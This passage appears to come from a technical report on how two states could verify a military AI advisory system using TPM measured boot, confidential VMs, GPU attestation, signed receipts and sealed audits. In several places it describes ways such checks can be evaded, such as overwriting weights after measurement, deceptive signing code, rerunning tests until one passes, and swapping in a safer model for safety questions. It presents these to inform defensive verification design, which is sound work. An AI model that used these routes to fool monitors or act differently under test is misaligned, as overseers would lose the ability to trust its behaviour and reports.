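This also saves time. A loader that hashes a terabyte at 2 gigabytes per second needs more than eight minutes before the system can start, whereas dm-verity hashes data as it is read. But a disk image suits only the parts that stay fixed, and it doesn't produce the salted manifest that A and B agreed on. To produce that manifest, A's engineers would have to write the loader from step 5. It recomputes the manifest from the files and the secret salts, then extends the reserved register before starting the engine.

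No ordinary server measures the model by default. Sokolov tested the idea on an emulated TPM, with one register holding a digest that stood in for the model. When he substituted another digest, the signature remained valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. An old report replayed against a new nonce also failed. The experiment tested the protocol, not real hardware, and Sokolov never hashed an actual model. He calls measuring the model an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today.

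Standards for reference values are also less developed for models than for firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines a file format that manufacturers can use to publish the expected measurements of a machine's boot software. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek lists the lack of an equivalent for weights and adapters as a gap in current standards. He works for DigiCert, which sells attestation services, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Two states could do without a general standard by agreeing on a format between themselves.

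### What the record leaves out

Measured boot records what the machine loaded, which may differ from what its memory holds later. If an administrator at A's headquarters attached a debugging tool to the running engine and overwrote some of the weights, no register would change. Some inference engines can also load an adapter while they run, and the record would include it only if the engine measured it first. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) write in *VECODI* that attestation certifies which software a device has installed but does not guarantee what it computes afterwards. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of a running system's memory out of their scope, describing it as a problem that researchers are still working on.

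A and B could narrow this gap by agreeing on a kernel that allows no debugging tools, remote logins or unlisted programs, since measured boot would cover those restrictions. Software faults would remain. In BootHole, a malformed configuration file could make GRUB run arbitrary code, even though GRUB was genuine and correctly signed and its hash would have matched. Hardware that isolates a running program can help with outside interference, but A could still restart the machine with other software after B had accepted a report.

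Ordinary maintenance causes the opposite problem, a mismatch without any cheating. A firmware update changes register 0, and a kernel patch changes the registers that the bootloader extends. The approval lists change too. NSA reported in December 2025 that the industry was replacing secure boot certificates from 2011, which were close to expiring, with ones from 2023. If B's experts tested a server before the replacement, its register 7 would hold a different value afterwards, even though the AI system was identical. B could see from the log which entry had changed, but would still have to decide whether the new software was harmless. NSA found that few vendors publish hashes for this purpose. If A builds its own military version of the kernel, only A can supply the new hash, and B would need to inspect the change for itself.

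AI servers have a further weakness, because the host's TPM records how the host's main processor boots. A typical server for large models also contains eight accelerators (the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic), several network cards and a management controller, which lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. All of these can run their own firmware. The Trusted Computing Group treats a management controller as a separate environment and requires that it not interfere with the measurement of the host, but that requirement doesn't stop A from altering the controller. The group classes a device that only responds to requests from the host as a peripheral, however powerful its processing engine, and an accelerator seems to fit that description.

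Register 2 covers code stored on an add-in card that the host's firmware runs during start-up, but not necessarily the firmware that runs inside the card. A newer protocol, SPDM, lets a card give the host a signed measurement of its internal firmware, which the host can add to the log. This works only if both the card and the host support SPDM and someone has turned it on. Without such evidence, B could confirm every file that the host loaded and still know little about the chips that perform the calculation.

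### What the US government requires

If A were the United States, many of its military servers would already contain a TPM. Department of Defense Instruction 8500.01, issued in March 2014, directs the department's organisations to buy computers with one. The NSA advises buyers to specify a TPM when ordering national security systems, which include classified military networks. A TPM that exists only in software, with no link to security hardware, doesn't meet the requirement.

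NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) recommends testing every server, laptop and desktop on arrival. The machine should have secure boot enabled, an active TPM, and a valid platform certificate. The certificate is a signed record from the manufacturer that has to match the components inside the machine. The buyer should treat a machine that fails as defective and return it.

Buying the TPM is mandatory, but only some uses of it are required. The department's technical guides require it for protecting login credentials on centrally managed machines, and many organisations also use it to meet the rule that they encrypt stored data. Both uses protect secrets on the machine. Monitoring boot measurements, the use that matters to B, is only recommended. NSA explains that some of the recommended uses could reduce device availability too much for some missions, though it expects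 more of them to become mandatory as the technology matures. A would have a serious problem if an unexpected hash stopped a command system from starting in a crisis.

NSA's guidance on TPMs covers servers, so it applies to the host computer of an AI system, but it doesn't mention AI models, weights or accelerators. It also assumes that the department is checking its own machines. NSA found in November 2024 that, even for that purpose, nobody sold a complete system that collected TPM reports, compared them with published reference values and acted on the result in real time. NSA's own open-source tool, HIRS, could combine the reports and detect changes to hardware and firmware, but it couldn't automatically import known-good measurements from vendors.

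## How trusted execution environments attest a running model

Measured boot leaves B with two large gaps. An administrator at A's headquarters could overwrite the weights after the machine measured them, and the host's record contains little about the chips that run the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) narrows both gaps. It is an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's operators.

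On servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs the VMs, can normally read and change everything in their memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, and detects attempts to alter it from outside.

Cloud customers rent confidential VMs to keep their data from the company that owns the server. B has no reason to hide A's data from A, but would want a confidential VM to stop A's administrators from attaching a debugging tool from the host and changing the running model.

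A would benefit too, because the report, unlike a TPM's record, covers only the software inside one confidential VM and the processor firmware that protects that VM. A can keep the rest of the server's software secret, and patching the host's operating system doesn't change the measurement.

The protection only covers access from outside the VM. If the software inside includes a remote login, A's administrators can use it to change the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that confidential computing doesn't protect against a malicious workload image from the model provider or against vulnerable inference code. In NVIDIA's setting, the model provider and the machine's operator are different companies that don't fully trust each other. A fills both roles, so B's experts would have to inspect the image for logins and update tools before agreeing to its reference value.

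### From launch to signed report

Intel's technology for confidential VMs is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). It produces a report in five steps:

1. The hypervisor loads the VM's first contents, mainly its virtual firmware, into protected memory. The TDX module, an Intel program that runs in a mode the hypervisor can't enter, hashes them into a register called MRTD, which stays fixed once the VM starts.
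2. As the VM boots, its firmware, bootloader and kernel hash what they load and extend four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, by the same rule that a TPM uses.
3. The VM receives B's nonce and asks the processor for a report. With the request it supplies 64 bytes of its own choice, called REPORTDATA.
4. The processor puts the registers and REPORTDATA into a report. A separate Intel program on the same machine checks the report and signs it, which turns it into a quote.
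5. B checks the signature, follows the certificates from the signing key through the individual processor to Intel's root key, and compares the registers with the reference values.

The weights are far too large for the first step, so a program inside the VM has to measure them later. According to *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), container software commonly extends RTMR2 and the application itself extends RTMR3. The loader that A's engineers wrote for measured boot could therefore recompute the manifest and extend RTMR3 with *r* before it starts the inference engine. Software can't reset these registers while the VM runs. B must check RTMR3 as well, because checking only MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1 could confirm that the VM is genuine and has the right firmware without giving B any information about the model.

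REPORTDATA carries the nonce, and it also lets B talk to the VM afterwards. The VM generates two pairs of keys in its protected memory, one for an encrypted connection and one for signing answers. The nonce and the two public keys don't fit into 64 bytes, so the VM supplies a hash of them. In simplified form, Tsyrulnikov's construction is

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label ‖ K ‖ S ‖ *n*)

where K is the public key for the connection, S is the public key for signing, *n* is the nonce and the label names the protocol. SHA-512 gives exactly 64 bytes. Once B has checked the quote, it can encrypt messages to K and know that only the VM it has just checked can read them, provided that the software inside doesn't leak the private key. Whether the officers use that VM is a separate question.

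B also has to read the settings in the quote, because a VM in debug mode lets the host look inside but its quote still has a valid signature. For assurance in live use, Tsyrulnikov requires the checker to reject debug mode, as well as processors with outdated firmware or certificates the maker has revoked.

In AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, a small security processor inside the main chip hashes the VM's initial memory into a launch measurement. The report has a 64-byte field that works like REPORTDATA. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret in the chip and its own firmware version. AMD certifies that key through a certificate chain that ends at AMD's root key. If A put back an old firmware version with a known flaw, the chip would derive a different key, and B could tell which version that key belonged to.

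SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel's four later registers. Designers can instead use a virtual TPM, a program that runs inside the protected area and imitates a TPM chip. B can rely on the virtual TPM's record only if the launch measurement covers that program.

### Adding the GPU

The processor's report doesn't cover the accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 and its later data-centre GPUs address this with a confidential-computing mode. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the H100's mode works only with a host processor that supports TDX or SEV-SNP, so the GPU can extend a confidential VM but not replace one. The driver inside the VM opens an encrypted session with the GPU, and the host can access only encrypted data passing between them.

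*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity. Each GPU contains a secret in its fuses, tiny circuits that the factory sets permanently, and a certificate identifies the GPU as a genuine NVIDIA device. The GPU derives an attestation key from the secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the key to sign a report containing the measurements and the firmware and driver versions. The checker downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for those versions and compares them with the report. The checker would also need evidence that confidential mode is on and debugging is off.

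This covers much of the accelerator firmware that the host's TPM missed, but the GPU's report doesn't identify the weights. B still depends on the loader inside the VM for that. NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies it and publishes the reference values, so B has to trust one company for all three.

The two reports could come from different machines unless something ties them together. Software in the VM therefore collects both with the same nonce. It can bind them more tightly by adding a hash of the GPU's report to REPORTDATA:

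REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label ‖ K ‖ S ‖ *n* ‖ H(GPU report))

Tsyrulnikov's construction has an optional place for a hash of additional evidence, which could serve this purpose. The processor will sign any 64 bytes the VM supplies, so B relies on the measured software to have collected the report from the GPU it actually uses. Intel and AMD have designed extensions, TDX Connect and SEV-IO, that let a device work directly with a confidential VM's protected memory, but according to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential GPUs don't support them yet.

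The terabyte of weights from the earlier example would fit on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, which have about 183 gigabytes of usable memory each. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware on such a server also encrypts traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. B would need nine reports, one from the VM and one from each GPU.

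A larger model may have to run across several servers. Four servers would produce 36 reports, each about a single VM or GPU, and none would show that the 36 parts together form the system that advises the officers. The traffic between the servers also needs protection, because a machine between them could alter the intermediate results they exchange. Tsyrulnikov notes that an IETF working group is still developing ways to combine evidence from several parts of a system. Until it finishes, A and B could write software that makes each VM verify any other VM's report before exchanging data with it.

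### What the protection costs

A is more likely to accept confidential VMs if they don't slow its system much, but measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with protection on and off on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a single older GPU in Google's cloud.

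| Study | Hardware | Model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Throughput about 1.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Throughput about 3% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | Throughput 15% lower, first output 22% later |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Throughput 17% lower, first output 28% later |

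Wang and colleagues give the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the protected machine's lower throughput. The table divides by the unprotected machine's throughput, as is usual. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found a smaller loss on the H100, 4 to 8%, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* reports the same trend on the newer H200.

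With protection on, the GPU's own arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because each instruction to start a piece of GPU code passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured an increase from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds per instruction. They wrote a test program that imitates a language model and needs about 181 of these instructions for each step of its output. When the processor sent them one at a time, a step took 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. When it submitted the whole sequence as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, the step took 4% longer.

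Throughput therefore depends heavily on the software configuration. On a single B200, the standard release of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, lost 35 to 39% of its throughput in one common mode. With full CUDA graphs and patches for confidential computing, the loss fell below 1%. Poor tuning may also explain part of the slowdown on the H100, but Wang and colleagues didn't trace the source of the delays. A command system would need careful tuning because the fixed overhead of each step would be spread across only a few officers.

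Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting low overhead. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or how much longer a confidential VM takes to start. Overhead is also higher for training than for inference, and their training runs on eight B200s lost 10 to 13% of their performance.

Confidential mode can change which GPU code runs as well as how fast it runs. It blocks multicast, a way of sending the same data to several GPUs at once, so code that depends on multicast has to use another method. That method may round numbers differently and so occasionally change a word of the model's answer. If A will deploy its system in confidential mode, B's experts should test it in that mode.

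### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

A model's owner can also encrypt the weights so that a machine that fails the check can't run them. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for a model company whose customer owns the machines. The company encrypts the weights, prepares the VM image and lists the approved measurements. The customer then starts the image. A verifier sends a nonce, and software in the VM returns evidence about the processor, the GPU and the VM's contents. If everything matches, a service called a key broker sends the decryption key over a secure channel, and the VM decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

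In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such arrangements. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the attestation binds the broker's single-use challenge to the workload's measurement and to a temporary key. The broker then encrypts the model's key so that only that workload can open it. The owner can withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

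OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, but its public demonstration runs both the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that come with the standard check the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so passing them shows nothing about a real chip. Pogorelec adds that even a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the key from the hardware.

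B lacks a remedy when A's machine fails a check. The two states could try to provide one through key release, by entrusting the decryption key to a joint broker that would refuse it to any altered machine. But A trained the model, so it can keep an unencrypted copy and load it on another machine. A would also be reluctant to let a broker that B partly controls decide whether its command system starts during a crisis. Joint control makes more sense if A obtains the model from a foreign supplier and never holds the unencrypted weights.

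### Receipts for single answers

If A's system gave disastrous advice, both states might want to know which configuration produced it. The machine's attestation quote wouldn't show this, because it describes the software and not any one response. Tsyrulnikov proposes a signed receipt for every response, in an Internet-Draft from July 2026 that the IETF classes as work in progress.

The receipt contains hashes of the model files, the request, the response and the VM's quote, along with the VM's measurements, the time and, optionally, a nonce. The VM signs the receipt with the private key that matches S. The checker verifies that signature and the quote, confirms that REPORTDATA contains S, and compares the measurements in the receipt with those in the quote. After an incident, A could show B the request and the response, and B could hash both and compare the results with the hashes in the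 receipt.

A should be careful about handing over receipts before then. The draft hashes requests and responses without a salt, so B could recover a short, standard recommendation by guessing, just as it could guess a number in an unsalted prompt.

A signing program written to deceive could put the tested model's hash on another model's answer, and the receipt's signature would still be valid. B would therefore have to inspect the program and confirm its measurement, as it does with the loader. The quote usually dates from when the VM started, so it doesn't show when the system gave the answer. B also can't tell from a set of receipts whether A has withheld some, unless a separate log records them all.

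Tsyrulnikov's current version covers only the CPU. He forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode, even though the GPU performs most of the model's computation.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

B may care more about one safeguard, such as the code that waits for the officer, than about the whole configuration. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a similar problem. A developer wants to keep an AI agent's prompt and design private but show users that a public guardrail, a program that screens requests and answers, was running.

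The guardrail runs inside a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, together with a wrapper program that sends all the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. The enclave measures the wrapper and the guardrail when it starts. The private agent loads afterwards, and the enclave doesn't measure it. For each answer, the enclave signs the measurement and a hash of the request and response. A user can check the signature offline and compare the measurement with the one for the public code.

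For the experiment, Jin and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, looked for harmful content, and the other, Loki, checked factual claims against web searches. The check caught every change the researchers made, whether to a line of guardrail code (10 trials), a byte of the attestation (100 trials) or the response (another 100 trials).

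Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave must hold all its software in memory.

The proof didn't cover the models because GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services. The enclave could show only which program had called them. Jin and colleagues also trusted Amazon, which owns the machines, to measure the code honestly, but B can't assume the same of A.

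The guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the tests. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer could also practise against it until a harmful answer got through. A flaw in the wrapper might let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

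The design could still suit the two states, because A could keep its prompt secret while B inspected the code that blocks orders. If that code only waits for the officer to press a key, A has much less room to trick it than a developer has to trick a classifier that misses nearly half of what it should catch. The agent would also need to have no other route to the weapons unit.

### A commercial service that customers can check

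Cohere, a Canadian AI company, combines most of these parts in a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes what happens before a customer's request reaches the model. On AMD servers, a program on the customer's computer sends a nonce to the confidential VM. The VM returns evidence about its processor and GPU, along with a public key it has bound to the report through the 64-byte field.

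The customer's program checks the processor's evidence against AMD's certificates and uses an online NVIDIA service to check the GPU's evidence. It then compares the measurements with the approved values. If they match, it encrypts the request with the VM's public key, so the machines that route the request can't read it. Otherwise it refuses to connect. This is the background-check model from RFC 9334. On Intel servers, Cohere uses the passport model, in which an Intel service appraises the evidence and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes.

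The approved values come from signed public releases. Cohere says the code behind them is open source and anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. A customer can therefore trace a hash to source code that an independent expert can read. A wouldn't publish the code of a command system, but it could let B's experts read the code and watch a rebuild on A's premises during the test.

Apple announced a similar approach in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. Apple uses its own chips, publishes the servers' software images and records the images' measurements in a public log. The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements appear in that log.

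Customers of both services are checking machines they don't own, as B would be. Unlike B, they can withhold their data if a check fails. The company running the service would also risk losing their business if anyone caught it tampering with its own servers. NVIDIA's threat model leaves out physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing or power use. A commercial customer may reasonably accept that risk, but A could give its engineers years alone with the machines B wants to check.

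## Tying the test results to the running system

A confidential VM can show B that A's machine has loaded the configuration with hash *r*. This helps B only if *r* belongs to the system B's experts tested. Running the test inside a trusted execution environment links *r* to the tested system, because the same protected software hashes the configuration, runs the test on it, and has the processor sign the hashes together with the score.

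Such a test also lets state A keep its weights secret and state B keep its questions secret. If A saw the questions, it could train the model to do well on only those.

### How a sealed test works

Suppose both states have read the code of a small test program and know the measurement it should produce. The test then takes five steps:

1. The program starts in a confidential VM, creates a pair of encryption keys in protected memory, and puts the public key into an attestation report.
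2. A and B each check the report. If it is valid, A uses the public key to encrypt its configuration, and B uses it to encrypt its test code and questions.
3. The VM decrypts both sets of files and hashes them.
4. The VM runs the test and calculates a score.
5. The processor signs the hashes and the score, and the VM shuts down without saving anything else.

On an Intel machine, the signed field could contain

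REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label ‖ *r* ‖ *c* ‖ *q* ‖ *s* ‖ *n*)

where *c* is the hash of the test code, *q* is a commitment to the questions, *s* is the score and *n* is B's nonce. B can keep its questions secret for years and still prove later which ones it asked.

Even a score can leak secrets. Suppose B wants to know the probability of attack at which A's system recommends dispersing the bombers. B could include a hundred questions asking whether that threshold is above 0%, above 1%, and so on up to 99%. If the model answered truthfully, the number of yeses would equal the threshold in percent. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the result of a confidential check to a few bits. A pass/fail result reveals at most one bit, but B learns less about how narrowly the system passed.

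With a purely cryptographic proof, neither state would have to trust a chip, but producing one is far too slow. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cite a method that needs up to 15 minutes to prove a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a test with 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly three years.

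AFTUNE is meant for models that don't fit into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The model runs on ordinary chips, and its operator commits to the intermediate results between blocks of layers. Later, a TEE recomputes a few randomly chosen blocks and compares its results with the committed ones, allowing for rounding differences. If the operator had replaced the whole model, checking any block would probably expose it. If the operator had altered only one block in twenty, checking one random block would have a 5% chance of finding the change, and 60 such checks would have about a 95% chance.

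### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of a sealed test. The prototype is designed for a situation where a model company won't share its weights, an auditor shows the questions only to a regulator, and neither trusts the cloud provider. It has to withstand an attacker who controls the network, and another with physical or administrator access who can copy memory, return a VM to an earlier state or exploit side channels. Attacks that only stop the service are out of scope.

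The design has three stages. In the optional first stage, a TEE quantises the model and signs the hashes of the original and the smaller copy. In the second, a TEE runs the auditor's code in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops the code from interfering with the measurements, and publishes the signed result in a public log. In the third, another TEE runs the model for users and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log.

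The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model, reduced to 4 bits per weight, on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, XSum tests short summarization, and ToxicChat contains user messages, some meant to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary CPUs, once with the same number of processor cores and once at the same hourly price. They also ran a 16-bit version on a GPU.

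| | Enclave | CPU, same cores | CPU, same price | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU with the same number of cores. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU; the 21.7-times figure they report compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. Most of that difference comes from running a language model on CPUs, and they expected an overhead of around five times on GPUs with confidential computing. The overhead measured later on such GPUs was much smaller.

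Before sending a prompt, a user of the finished service can confirm that the TEE runs the published software and that its model has an entry in the log. Each answer then comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can take the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The user still has to trust Amazon, which in this prototype both supplies the hardware and owns the machines.

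Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature covers the score, but in their pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, then publishes the score separately. If an engineer implemented the pseudocode as written, someone could attach a different score to a valid signature.

A company can audit the quantised copy and deploy the original. The signed record from the first stage proves that the quantised copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The 4-bit and 16-bit models differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, although other settings also differed between those runs. B should accept a result only for the exact version that A deploys.

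In the three CPU columns, the same 4-bit model's MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling of the answers. A could exploit this variation by repeating the test and releasing only the best result. A system that breaks a rule in 1% of trials has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 trials without a violation, but in a hundred attempts it has a nearly even chance of doing so at least once. The record of that attempt would be genuine. B should therefore issue one nonce for each agreed run and treat a missing result as a failure.

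### Property cards

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's training, accuracy and limits. Readers normally have to trust the developer that it is correct. In *LAMINATOR*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) propose attaching signed evidence to each entry. For accuracy, a TEE runs the model on a test set and signs the result along with hashes of the model and the test set. For a single answer, it signs hashes of the model, the input and the output.

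Because both records contain the model's hash, a reader can link them and conclude that a particular answer came from a model with a known accuracy. A third party can add a certificate that the test set is suitable. The reader also needs a list of which TEE programs may certify which properties, since a program written to deceive could sign a false accuracy figure.

LAMINATOR ran on Intel SGX, an older TEE that protects a single program. Duddu and colleagues tried it on small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Certifying accuracy added at most 0.35% to the running time. Certifying single answers was relatively slow, because the hardware signature took longer than the smallest model needed to answer. When the TEE instead created a key, attested it once, and used it to sign each answer, the extra time for that model fell from 29.7 to 0.9 milliseconds per answer.

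An overlapping team extended the idea to language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, and their record of a test covers the model, its tokenizer, the test data, the score and the GPU's own attestation. They also dealt with data sets too large for protected memory. If a program hashes such a file first and reads it later, an attacker can change it in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together:

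total = h(record₁ ‖ 1) × h(record₂ ‖ 2) × …

The multiplication is modulo a large prime. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the program can read the records in any order and get the same product. The number attached to each record makes it possible to detect an attacker swapping two of them.

| | Hardware | Largest model | What the signed test record joins | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
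| Schnabl and colleagues | Nitro Enclave, CPU | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | Model, test code, test data, score | 2.2 times the price of the same CPU cores |
| Duddu and colleagues | Intel SGX, CPU | Classifier, 14.7 million parameters | Model, test data, accuracy | Up to 0.35% more time |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel TDX and H100 | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 GB | Model, tokenizer, test data, score, GPU report | 1 to 3% more time on MMLU, or 8 to 13% with data on disk |

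The overheads have different baselines. Schnabl and colleagues compared their enclave with an unprotected machine, while the other two teams measured only what their records added to a machine already running in protected mode. Chantasantitam and colleagues report slightly lower percentages than the table because they divide by the longer time. A few thousand test questions fit easily into memory, so the lower range would apply to B.

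B's experts may also want to choose each question after seeing the system's last answer. PAL\*M supports this with a record that includes a hash of the whole conversation. Making this record for a session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B increased the running time from 227 to 256 seconds, mostly because the program had to hash the model. B sees the answers in such a session, so A has to decide how much to reveal.

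None of these three records lists every item on the manifest separately. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a record that adds a fixed system prompt, an adapter and private inputs from several parties. It hashes these inputs without salts, so the two states would have to add salts. They would do best to replace the model's hash in the record with *r*, which covers the whole configuration.

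Large commercial services offer little of this so far. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell confidential computing, but customers can't request inference in a TEE on their main model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attested inference at commercial scale would need a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. A and B would have to build their own, but only for a few machines.

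### Workload certificates

A sealed test covers one model that A chooses to present. In an appendix to their working paper, Baker and colleagues sketch a more ambitious scheme called hardware-backed workload certificates, in which the chips would document everything a cluster does. The scheme assumes that secure boot keeps certain system software on every chip, and that tampering with it leaves evidence. The software would do four things:

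1. When the operator loads a job, it takes a declaration of whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. It checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data, or signs a log so that the verifier can check later.
3. It runs the required tests on the declared model, or certifies that the operator's code ran them.
4. It keeps a count of the certificates, so that the operator can't quietly delete one.

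The verifier could also compare the certificates with the cluster's total capacity. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 600,000, the operator has to explain the remaining 120,000. Another option is to restrict chips that receive no confirmation that their certificates arrived. A would probably resist that for the same reason it would resist a joint key broker.

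This would help B with A's undeclared work on known machines, which a sealed test can't reveal, but not with hidden machines. An operator might also mix compliant chips with altered ones, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require a certificate from the others before working with them.

The second step is the hardest because an operator could disguise one computation as another, for example by encoding forbidden weights in harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open research problem, even when the system software is trustworthy. Their scheme is still a sketch, so the protocol below relies on a sealed test and ordinary attestation.

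### A complete protocol between two states

1. **Agree the manifest.** A and B list the parts of the configuration and decide which changes will require a new test. B's experts read the loader, the VM's software and the scaffold. B has to trust its own experts to notice a missing part or a hidden login.

2. **Commit.** A salts and hashes each part, calculates *r* and signs it. B does the same for its test code and questions. A can no longer adapt the system to the questions, and B can no longer change the questions to suit the system. Both have to trust the hash function and keep their salts secret.

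3. **Test.** Both states load their encrypted files into the sealed machine, which refuses to start if the files don't match the commitments. The machine imitates A's military network, so the system calls the same addresses as it will after deployment and simulated services answer. A has to trust the TEE to keep its weights from B, and B has to trust it to keep the questions from A and to measure honestly. They can reduce this dependence by guarding the machine together, as Baker and colleagues propose for small clusters that check AI work.

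4. **Sign the result.** The processor signs *r*, *c*, *q*, *s* and *n*, and both governments countersign the record. B has to trust that nobody has extracted the processor's signing key.

5. **Deploy.** A installs the same files and VM image on its own network. The loader recomputes *r* and extends it into a register before the model starts. B now has to trust hardware that it can no longer guard.

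6. **Challenge.** B sends a fresh nonce, and A's machine returns its attestation report. B has to trust that the report comes from the machine that advises the officers.

7. **Compare.** B checks the signature, the nonce, the boot measurements and the debug setting, then compares the reported hash with the *r* in the signed test result. B has to trust the chip maker's certificates and its own computers. If an agency does the checking, B also has to trust the agency.

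8. **Retest after a change.** A announces the change and supplies a new manifest. The old result no longer applies if the change affects a part that both states agreed to freeze, so they return to step 2. If A makes a change without announcing it, the next challenge should reveal a mismatch. B has to trust that A doesn't make a change just after one challenge and undo it before the next.

The protocol requires much more trust for the deployed system than for the test. The test takes place once, on a machine that both states can watch, while the deployed system may run for years in a building that B's experts can't enter. Steps 5 and 6 are therefore much weaker than steps 3 and 4, even though they use the same cryptography.

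### What B can infer from a match

If step 7 succeeds and B has good reason to trust the hardware, B knows that the same files define the computation in the test and in the command centre. B doesn't yet know that the system will behave the same way in both.

The test may have missed a deliberate trick. Baker and colleagues describe one in which the operator's code swaps in a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. If the manifest listed both models and the code that chooses between them, every hash would match, so B's experts would have to find the trick by reading the code in step 1.

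Even a sound test leaves some uncertainty. Suppose B wants to know how often the system recommends an attack based on a single unconfirmed radar report, and the system never does so in 500 independent trials. B can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%, because a system with that rate would pass all 500 trials only one time in twenty (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the command centre handled 10,000 such reports a year, a rate just under 0.6% would still produce almost 60 attack recommendations.

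That calculation also assumes the reports in the field resemble those in the test. B's experts don't know what A's sensors produce, and in a real crisis the reports may be unlike any that either state has seen. A could encrypt a sample of past reports and load it into the sealed machine, so that B could test the system on realistic inputs without reading them. But A would choose the sample and could leave out the cases most likely to embarrass it.

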